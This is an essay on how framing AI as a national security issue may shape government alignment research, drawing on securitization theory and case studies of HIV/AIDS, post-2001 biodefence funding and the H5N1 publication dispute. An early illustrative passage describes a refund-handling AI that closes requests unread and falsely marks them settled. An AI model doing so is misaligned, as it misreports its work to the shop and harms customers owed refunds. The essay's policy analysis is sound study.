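# How Security Framing Shapes Government Research on AI Alignment

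## What it means to turn an issue into a security issue

Several governments employ scientists to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials in both countries increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, and US Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold for cyber abilities to determine which models it covers.

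An institute of this kind may carry on under a new name exactly as before. But its staff may also drop some subjects for others, publish less of what they find, or stop working with anyone who lacks a security clearance, the government's certificate that it trusts a person with secrets. Social scientists have studied such changes since the 1990s, in fields from migration to epidemics, under the name of *securitization*: the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat so grave that a government may set normal rules aside. (The financial practice of the same name is unrelated.)

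### What the institutes study

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to handle refund requests. An aligned system pays the valid ones, refuses the rest, and asks a person when a request exceeds the amount the shop has authorized. Now suppose the developers trained the system to shorten the queue, and it learns to close requests unread and mark them as settled. This is *misalignment*, which means that the system pursues an aim, or uses a means, that its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool. For example, a fraudster might have a system write ten thousand plausible refund requests, which it does as instructed.

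The boundary between misuse and misalignment is not sharp, since a system that helps a fraudster has arguably overstepped its developers' limits. Still, misuse involves a culprit with a motive, whom the police or the army can pursue, while misalignment results from bad training and has no such culprit. This difference matters because security institutions have long experience of dealing with culprits.

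Governments do some alignment research in-house, where staff scientists might train a small model to hide its mistakes and then try to catch it doing so. Government testers may also examine what a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) can do and how it behaves before a company releases it, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. They may check whether it can write working malware, which bears on misuse, or whether it reports honestly on its own work, which bears on misalignment. Governments also pay universities and nonprofits to do research. Grant programmes need a good deal of openness, because outsiders cannot work on a problem that nobody will describe to them, but testing can be done entirely in private, and the company that owns the model may well prefer that.

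### The theory of securitization

The standard account comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the main text of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. It starts from the idea that some utterances perform an action rather than describe something. For example, a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". The book treats calling something a security problem as the same kind of act, by which the speaker claims the right to handle it by special means.

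A *securitizing actor*, usually somebody with authority such as a minister or a general, makes a *securitizing move* by presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable. This *referent object* is traditionally the state, but it may be a nation, an economy or humanity. If the *audience* accepts the move, the actor is allowed to take *extraordinary measures*, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) reduces the rhetoric to three elements: an existential threat, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to bypass established norms.

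Whether an issue becomes a security issue depends mostly on the audience. *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* (Rushton 2009) quotes the 1998 book's statement that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". A minister who warns parliament that a hostile state will use AI to shut down the power grid has presented AI as a security issue. The move succeeds if parliament then agrees to secret testing that it would have refused a year earlier, and fails if the members ignore the warning.

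Buzan and his co-authors place public issues on a spectrum, which Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) describe and amend in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*. Nonpoliticized issues, which the state does not deal with, are at one end. Politicized issues are in the middle and belong to public policy, so governments make decisions about them and spend money on them. Securitized issues are at the other end, and officials handle them quickly, sometimes breaking normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum object that almost nothing is nonpoliticized by this definition, because states regulate nearly everything. They propose to call an issue nonpoliticized when it draws little attention and specialists settle it by consensus. Their version fits AI research fairly well. A committee on testing standards is nonpoliticized, a parliamentary row over AI and jobs is politicized,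 and a classified testing programme is at least partly securitized.

*Desecuritization* is the reverse process, in which an issue returns from emergency treatment to ordinary politics and public debate. The Copenhagen School prefers it as the long-term aim, arguing that citizens have more room to debate an issue there than when it is treated as a threat to defend against.

Real threats go through this process too. Even if an asteroid were approaching, someone would have to persuade a legislature of the danger. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, a successful move proves only that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the danger is real. The theory deliberately excludes judgments about the size of the threat, which makes it easy to apply to many issues but harder to use for explaining a particular policy.

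### What the critics changed

Critics soon found the scheme too loose to apply without further work. Stritzel (2007) finds it vague and sees internal tensions in it. The 1998 book offers three conditions that make a move more likely to succeed: the speaker follows the usual form of a security argument, holds a position of authority, and points to something that people already tend to fear, such as tanks at a border. But the book discusses the audience only briefly, though success is supposed to depend on it, and defines it as whomever the speaker tries to convince. For an AI institute, that could mean the finance ministry that funds it, the companies that lend it their models, or the researchers who might resign, and these groups may not agree.

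Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist whose 2005 article Hansen and Nissenbaum take up, focused on the audience and its circumstances. He argued that a securitizing actor succeeds by fitting the message to listeners' existing feelings, needs and experiences. A warning about attacks on the power grid, for example, is more persuasive the week after a blackout. Because the same words can succeed in one country or year and fail in another, studying only the text of a speech will not explain its effect.

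Didier Bigo went further and shifted attention from politicians to the professionals who manage threats, such as police, border guards and intelligence analysts. In Bigo's view, these professionals make security through routine, and they extend the authority they earned against spies and terrorists to new targets. Balzacq, Bigo and colleagues (2010) share the Copenhagen School's interest in how issues become security issues but criticize its focus on the speeches of governments and parliaments. They ask scholars to also study everyday practices and the technical, material and historical conditions behind them. On this account, a research institute's work can become a security issue without any minister using the word "threat". An intelligence agency might second two people to the staff, the team might move to a building where visitors need clearance, and a lawyer might add a confidentiality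 clause to the standard contract. Together, these routine steps may change the work more than a speech would. The weakness of this approach is that it makes the concept too broad. Many offices have locked doors and confidentiality clauses without anybody having declared an emergency, so routine counts as evidence only where it departs from what similar bodies do.

The closest precedent for AI is computer security. In 1998 Buzan and his co-authors dismissed the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt at securitization without "cascading effects on other security issues". Eleven years later Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that the attempt had succeeded. As institutional evidence, they cited President Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure, the prominent place of cyber security in the Department of Homeland Security, President Bush's 2003 national cyberspace strategy, and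 a NATO-backed cyber defence centre set up in Estonia in 2008. They describe the change as computer security plus securitization, because officials tied computer scientists' worries about bugs and break-ins to the survival of the state and the economy.

Early writers on cybersecurity distinguished attacks by hostile people from dangers that arise because complex systems behave unpredictably, which some called "cyberspace safety". This distinction, which later received less attention, closely parallels the one between misuse and misalignment in AI.

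Hansen and Nissenbaum's most useful term is *technification*, which means presenting an issue as so technical that only certain experts may speak on it. Experts gain authority because most citizens and politicians cannot follow the details, and because military and commercial secrecy hides many of them. The choice of what to protect, and from whom, then looks like an engineering question, so people don't debate it. Their example is Estonia in April and May 2007, when attackers took down the websites of the president, the parliament, news media and the two largest banks by flooding them with traffic. The trigger was the government's removal of a Soviet war memorial, which many Russian-speaking Estonians took as a threat to their standing in the country. In international coverage, computer experts' statements about the origin and spread of the attacks displaced that grievance. The case also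 shows that audiences can respond differently to the same events. Newspapers wrote of the first war in cyberspace, while Estonia's NATO allies sent experts but declined to treat the attacks as grounds for collective defence.

Technification also complicates desecuritization. If officials hand a security issue to technicians, the alarm may subside without public debate replacing it. Hansen and Nissenbaum rightly insist on distinguishing technification from desecuritization. An AI institute that stopped speaking of threats and simply called its work too specialized for outsiders would not have returned that work to ordinary politics.

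The last revision concerns scale. The Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups, because such groups easily cast one another as threats, whereas few audiences respond to an appeal on behalf of the whole world. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) returned to the neglected level above the state. *Macrosecuritization* is securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as all of humanity. It can gather many national securitizations under one heading, as the Cold War did. AI can be presented as a threat at either level. The referent object is the nation when people warn that a rival power will gain the better models, and humanity when they warn that misaligned systems could escape everyone's control. The first warning is a reason for secrecy towards rivals, while the second is a reason for some cooperation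 with them.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. The technical organizations leaned towards macrosecuritization, while the government texts were split between threat-based and risk-based language. Threat-based texts name an adversary and call for urgent and exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based texts describe diffuse conditions that could lead to harm and call for precaution and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is mostly risk-based. Across the corpus, "security" appeared with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times, so security language need not imply an enemy. The study covers only language, and the article was submitted to the journal in November 2024, before either institute changed its name. Still, it suggests that threat-based framing should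 favour research on misuse, which already involves an adversary, over research on misalignment, unless officials come to regard the misaligned system itself as the adversary.

### HIV/AIDS at the UN Security Council

AIDS is the non-military example on which scholars have tested the theory most rigorously. For most of the epidemic's first two decades, health ministries and aid agencies were responsible for dealing with it. On 10 January 2000, the UN Security Council, the body responsible for international peace, discussed its impact in Africa, with US Vice-President Al Gore presiding. Rushton identifies Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, as the driving force behind the meeting. Holbrooke reportedly had to overcome Russian and Chinese opposition to hold it, and neither delegation spoke. Six months later, the Council warned in *Resolution 1308 (2000)* that the pandemic, "if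 unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security".

In the theory's terms, Holbrooke was the securitizing actor and the other members of the Council were the audience. The referent objects were the stability of badly affected states and the peacekeeping forces that the UN sent to unstable ones. Advocates argued that illness and early death would deplete governments and armies, and that war would in turn spread the virus.

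Extraordinary measures are harder to find in the resolution. Four of its six operative paragraphs deal with the health, training and testing of peacekeepers and other personnel, and the Council uses mild terms such as "encourages", "requests" and "expresses keen interest". The testing it recommends is voluntary and confidential. In the preamble, the Council also stresses the role of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, the UN organs that normally handle health and development.

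Peter Piot, then head of the UN's AIDS programme, nevertheless said in 2005 that the resolution had transformed how the world viewed the disease. Rushton is more sceptical. Council members doubted the claims, the resolution is narrow in scope, and the Council later seemed to draw back. When the General Assembly held a special session on AIDS in 2001, delegates said strikingly little about security. Rushton concludes that securitization comes in degrees and that AIDS never reached a high degree of it within the UN. On the text of the resolution alone, Rushton's reading seems better. Piot was also not a detached witness, since he had taken part in the Council's discussions.

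The best-known argument about whether HIV/AIDS should have been framed as a security issue is *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (Elbe 2006), which describes a dilemma. Security language could raise awareness and bring in resources for programmes that badly needed both. But it also pushes the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with the virus. Both effects come from treating the issue as exceptional, which is why people give it priority. An advocate for AI research who tells a treasury that alignment is a matter of national survival faces a similar dilemma.

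Elbe's ethical argument concerns what security language tends to do and leaves open how much effect it had. Feldbaum (2009), in *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, traced the link between the disease and national security from 1985 to 2007, drawing on 27 interviews. He weighed the link's risks and benefits and judged that it had played a major and little-recognized part in efforts to fight the pandemic. This is evidence that the security language had practical effects, but it does not establish how much of the new funding the framing brought in. In the same few years that funding rose, a steep fall in the price of AIDS drugs made mass treatment in poor countries affordable for the first time, and activists campaigned hard for it, so governments might have provided the money even without the security framing.

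### What one can observe

Applying the theory to AI research requires identifying what can be observed. Speeches and new names are signs of an attempt to present AI as a security issue. Any effects of that attempt should appear in what the research covers, how secret it is, and who takes part.

*Scope* means which risks a government studies. The evidence comes from institutes' mandates (their written tasks), budgets, job advertisements and publications. Suppose an institute spends 20 million of its 50 million pounds on misalignment, and its budget then doubles, with all the new money going to research on cyberattacks. The share for misalignment falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the amount stays the same. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on whether one cares about the government's priorities or about the amount of alignment research in the world, and both concerns are reasonable.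 Publications lag behind research, so a paper that appears this spring may report work from a programme that closed last year.

The formal signs of *secrecy* include classification, which legally marks information as secret and penalizes those who disclose it, and prepublication review, which requires researchers to show a paper to officials before publishing it. Informal signs include an institute replacing a forty-page test report with a press release, or naming the models it has examined but no longer publishing the results. Some secrecy predates any security framing, because companies protect trade secrets and sensible testers don't publish working instructions for an attack. The relevant questions are therefore whether secrecy has increased and whether it now covers material that could not help anyone do harm, such as a method for detecting dishonest answers, as opposed to a method for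 breaking into a bank.

*Participation* concerns who may take part. The clearest indicator is whether researchers need security clearances, which usually exclude foreign citizens and often take months to obtain. Other indicators are who may use the models, data and computers the work requires, and whether officials consult anyone outside government and the large companies before they decide. Participation can narrow even while publication continues, since an institute may publish all its results without letting outsiders choose research questions or check the findings.

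These indicators obscure one another. If an institute stops publishing papers on misalignment, its scientists may have stopped the research or continued it in secret. An outsider can distinguish the two only through budgets, staff lists or the testimony of former employees.

### Why a change does not prove its cause

Suppose a government renames its institute in February, and by December the institute has cut its work on misalignment, published less and ended two university partnerships. The new framing is an obvious possible cause, but there are others. An election may have brought in ministers who disliked the old programme and would have ended it under any name. The treasury may have cut every research body's budget that year, which would have reduced partnerships and publications anyway. Or the threat itself may have grown. If models have become much better at breaking into computers,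 a competent institute will put more people on the problem and be more careful about what it publishes.

The order of events can also mislead. Managers may shift an institute towards cyber security first and then choose a name to fit, so the new name reflects the change rather than causing it. They may also adopt security language because it makes treasury funding easier to get, and continue the same work as before.

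Some evidence can distinguish between these explanations. If the cuts began before the reframing, the reframing did not cause them. If a comparable body with the same budget squeeze but no security mandate kept its open partnerships, tight money becomes a weaker explanation. Cuts made only to save money should affect all programmes alike, whereas cuts driven by a threat-based framing should spare work on adversaries and affect the rest. The best evidence is documents or testimony in which officials explained the cuts at the time, though officials sometimes give the reasons that sound best rather than their actual ones.

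The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the threat really did grow. A growing threat would give officials good reason both to speak of security and to change the research, so the two would occur together even if the words had no effect. Securitization theory is little help here because it sets aside the question of how large the threat is. Ruling out this explanation requires evidence about the threat itself, and the government may have classified the best of it.

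## American germ research after the anthrax letters of 2001

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) reports that 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The study of dangerous bacteria had until then belonged mostly to medicine and public health, but it now became part of national defence. Because the change was so sudden, comparing budgets and grant counts before and after it is a fairly good test of how a security framing affects a science.

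In the terms of securitization theory, the Bush administration made the securitizing move and Congress was the audience that accepted it, with support from both parties. The science agencies soon took up the language. Palmore, Folkers and colleagues wrote of a "war on bioterrorism" in *The NIAID Research Agenda on Biodefense*. One of them was Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID handles infectious disease for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

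### Where the money came from

NIAID's biodefence budget grew about fortyfold between 2001 and 2005. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), and the shares are calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence | All other NIAID research | Biodefence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% |
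| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% |

Most of the increase came in a single step. The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for biodefence buildings, which NIH moved into the research line a year later. With that money included in the 2003 figure, biodefence grew by about 4 per cent in 2004, the same as everything else at the institute.

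Biodefence funding also covered more than its name suggests. NIAID's list of more than fifty priority organisms included influenza, the SARS virus, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*, as well as anthrax and smallpox. Some work on anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had supported was moved to the biodefence account. So part of the growth was relabelling, and part of the rest went to diseases that kill people through ordinary infection.

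Many microbiologists were still unhappy. Stanley Falkow of Stanford University complained in The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* that everybody was talking about bioterrorism but "there's really been no coordination". In March 2005 he was one of more than 750 people who signed a letter in *Science* to NIH director Elias Zerhouni. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organized the letter.

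*An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, signed by Altman, Bassler and colleagues, compared grants awarded in 1996–2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned a listed bioweapon agent rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457 (27 per cent), and grants for model organisms, the harmless or well-understood microbes that biologists use to study how cells work, fell from 490 to 289 (41 per cent). The signatories called this a diversion of money from projects of high importance for public health, and "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research". Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 of NIH's own staff scientists followed with a second letter, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

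NIAID replied that the money was new. The administration had decided to give it to some agency, whether NIH, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and without it NIH would have had $1.5 billion less in 2003. The institute also criticized the letter's method. The second period was eight months shorter than the first, and the signatories had examined only four of the panels that review grant applications. They had also searched a database of abstracts, in which more projects mention the word "plague" than study the plague bacterium.

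The first objection is correct, but it does not refute the criticism of the institute. After adjusting for the shorter period, the fall is still about 32 per cent for model organisms and 16 per cent for other pathogens.

The objection about panels is much stronger, and it can be checked against slides that NIH (2005) prepared for a meeting on the dispute that May. The four standing panels and the temporary panels attached to them approved 276 grants in 2000 and 242 in 2004, a fall of 12 per cent. The number approved by the standing panels alone fell from 222 to 119, but NIH had begun to send many applications to the temporary ones. The slides do not show applicants leaving these panels, since applications rose from 876 to 982, but their success rate fell from roughly 32 to 25 per cent. These totals may hide some loss, because the slides do not separate biodefence applications from the others.

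The slides also show that the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, not NIAID, funded most grants from the two panels for microbial physiology and genetics, which handled much of the model-organism work. Its awards through those panels held steady at 84 in 2003 and dropped to 65 in 2004. NIAID's biodefence programme could not have taken that money. A more likely cause of the drop is the one NIH gave, the end of Congress's multi-year doubling of the agency's budget. Growth in NIH's budget outside biodefence slowed from 15 per cent in 2001 to under 2 per cent in 2005.

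NIAID's grant counts fit this explanation. The number of non-biodefence projects rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. Spending on them continued to grow, so the average project cost more. However, these totals cover research on everything from AIDS to asthma, so they cannot show whether basic bacteriology lost grants.

NIAID's claim that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious disease research was false on one point, because it had already diverted some money. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, reported that the White House budget office had told the institute to secure 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Congress withdrew the money for the doses but left the order in place, and Fauci faced what he called "an unfunded mandate" of 233 million dollars over two years. For 2003 he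 took half of that year's share from biodefence and half from other programmes, including AIDS. The institute also shortened grants by six months. If the cost was split equally between the two years, the other programmes lost about 58 million dollars in 2003, or a little over 2 per cent of their budget.

The figures mostly support NIH's account of where the money came from. The letter was right that priorities had changed enormously, but its counts exaggerate what basic research lost, and it blames biodefence for a squeeze that had another main cause. Nobody can know how Congress would have treated microbiology without the attack. It might have given the field less money, perhaps while letting scientists decide how to spend it.

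### Who may handle the germs

The money came with restrictions on people. The history of these restrictions begins before 2001, and Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that designed the first version, recounts it in *Pathogen Security*. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, opened an account with a supplier of microbes by faxing false information on a fake letterhead. He then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone. No law prohibited him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, which officials call *select agents*. From April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received select agents had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

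This left out laboratories that had held their samples for years and never shipped any. When the FBI asked in 2001 who had the strain of anthrax found in the letters, the CDC could supply only a partial list. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and a bioterrorism law of June 2002 closed this gap.

The government lists the organisms it controls and reviews the list at least every two years. Any institution that wants to possess, use or transfer one must register and accept inspections. It may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and it sends their names and fingerprints to the government. The Attorney General's staff then check each person against criminal, immigration and intelligence records, and the CDC uses the results to grant or refuse access. By the end of 2012, more than 400 institutions had registered and over 13,000 people had approval.

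The law bars some people from working with anthrax, including anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and soldiers with a dishonourable discharge. It also bars citizens of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. An Iranian doctoral student on a visa is therefore barred whatever her record, while an Iranian colleague with a green card may apply.

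These rules mainly restricted who could do the research. Researchers could still publish their findings, and the dispute over whether journals should print certain bird flu experiments came a decade later.

It is hard to say how much the rules improved safety. Morse cites a review of incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but there is no comparable figure for earlier years. Many of the listed organisms also live in American soil and animals, where a trained person could collect them. The Justice Department concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters had come from a federal laboratory, so excluding foreigners would probably not have prevented the attack that inspired the law. The government acknowledged the problem of insiders in 2010, when President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents. A panel chose 13 agents,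 and employers must now continually assess the people who handle them.

As Morse recounts, drawing on the work of Jonathan Tucker, the German government treated bioterrorism as part of the general problem of infectious disease and passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It relied on safety legislation dating back to 1900, which requires scientists to have suitable training and a state licence. Framing may not fully explain the difference from the United States, because Germany had suffered only hoaxes.

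### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler was chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical centre and an authority on plague. In 2002 he brought back samples from patients in Tanzania, during research that federal agencies had reportedly encouraged. On 13 January 2003 he reported 30 vials missing. FBI agents arrived in Lubbock within hours, and Butler eventually told them that he had destroyed the vials by accident.

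The university had meanwhile been looking into his finances. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005), two drug companies had paid him half the money for clinical studies under separate contracts that his employer apparently didn't know about. Auditors had written to him about these contracts four days before he reported the loss. Prosecutors first charged him with 15 offences, 14 of which concerned the plague samples or his statements about them. They later added 54 financial charges.

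The jury convicted Butler on 44 of the 54 financial counts but on only three of the plague counts: exporting bacteria to Tanzania without a licence, breaking the rules on transporting hazardous materials, and putting a false statement on the waybill. It acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of smuggling the samples into the country. The judge, who said that his discoveries had saved millions of lives, sentenced him to two years in prison. The appeal court upheld the verdict, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2006.

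The Federation of American Scientists' *The Case of Thomas Butler* (2006) called the government's pursuit of Butler heavy-handed. His lawyer, Jonathan Turley, complained that prosecutors had compared his conduct to the medieval practice of catapulting plague corpses into walled cities. Butler is a poor example of a scientist punished only because of security fears, since he was convicted of financial crimes and the university had discovered the contracts before any vial went missing. But a dispute over study fees probably would not have brought in the FBI by itself, and a mislabelled parcel probably would not have exposed anyone to a possible life sentence in 1999.

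In a survey of select agent researchers published in 2009, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, and respondents rated the background check the most effective part of the system. Yet many feared that an accidental violation would ruin their careers, and 59 per cent said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions. Fear of the rules may lead some researchers to choose other organisms.

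### What the rules did to research

In a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues examined whether many of them had done so. They collected research papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the 2002 law, excluding those the rules could not affect, such as reviews. They traced who had written the papers and with whom, and compared the number of papers with the amount of federal funding. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

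The field grew by several measures. The yearly number of papers rose markedly, and new authors arrived. More institutions took part, although the researchers had expected work to retreat into a few approved centres. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research and shrank only in anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decline is hard to attribute to the rules, which should have affected those studies least. Authors also left the field faster than in the *Klebsiella* group, although Morse suggests that some were students who had finished their degrees.

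The striking result concerned cost. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, stressed the figure for anthrax in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

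Even after adjusting for the rise for *Klebsiella*, a paper on anthrax cost nearly four times as much as before, and a paper on Ebola about one and a half times as much. But the comparison cannot show that the rules were responsible, because anthrax received new rules and a flood of new money at the same time, while *Klebsiella* received neither. Money that arrives so quickly is likely to buy fewer papers per dollar, because some of it goes to buildings, product development and beginners. Morse adds that animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive and that universities had begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked for the CDC, which enforces the rules, but the objection is sound.

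Other evidence suggests that the rules did hinder research, though to a lesser extent. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades, and over 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations. Scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed had kept their collaborators but found that exchanging samples, especially with foreigners, had become slow and tedious. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that some laboratories had destroyed their collections rather than register them, though nobody knows how many did. In 2018, *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* was still proposing a framework for collecting the data needed to evaluate such policies properly.

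### What the programme was good for

Fauci defended the programme on the grounds that a laboratory or drug built for a deliberate outbreak would also help in a natural one. In 2005 this was largely a promise. NIAID could point out that its spending since 2000 had doubled on tuberculosis and more than tripled on *Salmonella*, and that a network of secure laboratories was under construction, the largest in Boston and in Galveston, Texas.

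The promise held up reasonably well during COVID-19. Scientists at Galveston worked with the live virus from early in the pandemic and tested whether blood from people who had received Pfizer's vaccine could neutralize new variants. Army scientists had earlier worked on the antiviral drug remdesivir as a candidate treatment for Ebola, and university groups with NIAID grants had shown that it acted on other coronaviruses. NIAID could therefore start a trial in February 2020. Among 1,062 hospital patients, the drug cut the median time to recovery from 15 days to 10, though it did not clearly reduce deaths.

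Biodefence contributed less to the vaccines. The Pentagon's research agency did award Moderna a grant of up to 25 million dollars in 2013. But the NIAID centre that helped design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine grew out of the search for an AIDS vaccine, and the centre's method of fixing the viral protein in the right shape came from work on RSV, a common respiratory virus of infants. The signatories of 2005 had wanted to protect this kind of research.

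Mpox is a better example for the programme's defenders. The government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack, and in 2022 that vaccine became the main American defence against a natural outbreak of a related virus. But the smallpox drug tecovirimat, which came from the same preparations, cleared mpox sores no faster than a placebo in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

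So the security money did buy things of general use. One or two outbreaks are not enough to show whether it bought more of them than the same sum would have if spent on ordinary infectious disease research. That sum may not have been available for ordinary research anyway, because Congress was offering it for defence. Elbe described the same bargain in the case of AIDS. It went better for microbiologists than it might have, mainly because a civilian agency used to funding universities controlled the money. NIAID made this point in 2005, warning that another agency might not have "embraced the academic microbiology and infectious diseases community".

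That arrangement is now changing. NIAID staff have been ordered to remove the language of biodefence and pandemic preparedness from the institute's website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Yet the *Interagency Agreement* between NIH and the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself), posted in September 2026, provides for NIH to transfer money to the department for drugs, tests and protective equipment against weapons, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. NIH will supply scientific data and expertise, and the department will award the contracts and grants.

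## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu experiments

The select agent rules did not restrict publication, but in December 2011 the US government asked two journals to remove the methods from two bird flu studies so that only selected readers would see them. Its advisers dropped the idea within four months, and American policy has since focused on which experiments the government funds.

### The experiments

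H5N1 is an influenza virus that has devastated bird populations. People rarely catch it and hardly ever pass it on, but by the time of the dispute, more than half of those with a known infection had died. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that this figure is disputed because it misses people who never saw a doctor. Health officials feared that the virus might evolve to spread easily between people, but nobody knew whether it could.

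Two groups with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. In 2011 each group produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for people. This showed that such adaptation was possible, but not how the altered viruses would behave in humans.

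Fouchier was one of the first to describe the result as a danger. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he spoke of "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press took it up eagerly. The New York Times ran an editorial about "an engineered doomsday". In securitization theory's terms, Fouchier helped make the securitizing move against his own paper, whether or not he meant to.

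### From redaction to publication

The journals, *Science* and *Nature*, had sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The US government created this board after the anthrax letters to give it nonbinding advice on *dual-use research*, meaning research whose results could be used for both good and harm. In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing such research before it began. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011. The board therefore had to judge the H5N1 experiments after they were finished.

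In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Their main concern was deliberate misuse, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the risk of accidents in other laboratories as secondary at that stage. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, endorsed the recommendation. The journals agreed, but *Science* required the government to produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

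*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* overstates the case when it calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. American cryptographers had dealt with prepublication review decades earlier, and in 2005 HHS asked another journal not to print a study of how botulinum toxin could contaminate the milk supply, but its editors printed it anyway. In 2011 the editors handling the H5N1 papers were willing to cooperate, which makes the later failure more informative.

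In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the work as safe and important but acknowledged the public alarm. The halt eventually lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The participants agreed that it was better to delay both papers and publish them in full than to publish parts of them quickly, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* names two dissenters from full publication, NSABB chairman Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci of NIAID.

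The US government asked the board to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March the members read revised manuscripts, questioned the two scientists, and received unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority supported publication because they thought the revised papers would not directly enable anyone to do harm in the near term, and the results might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. Outsiders could not fully check either judgment because some of the evidence was secret.

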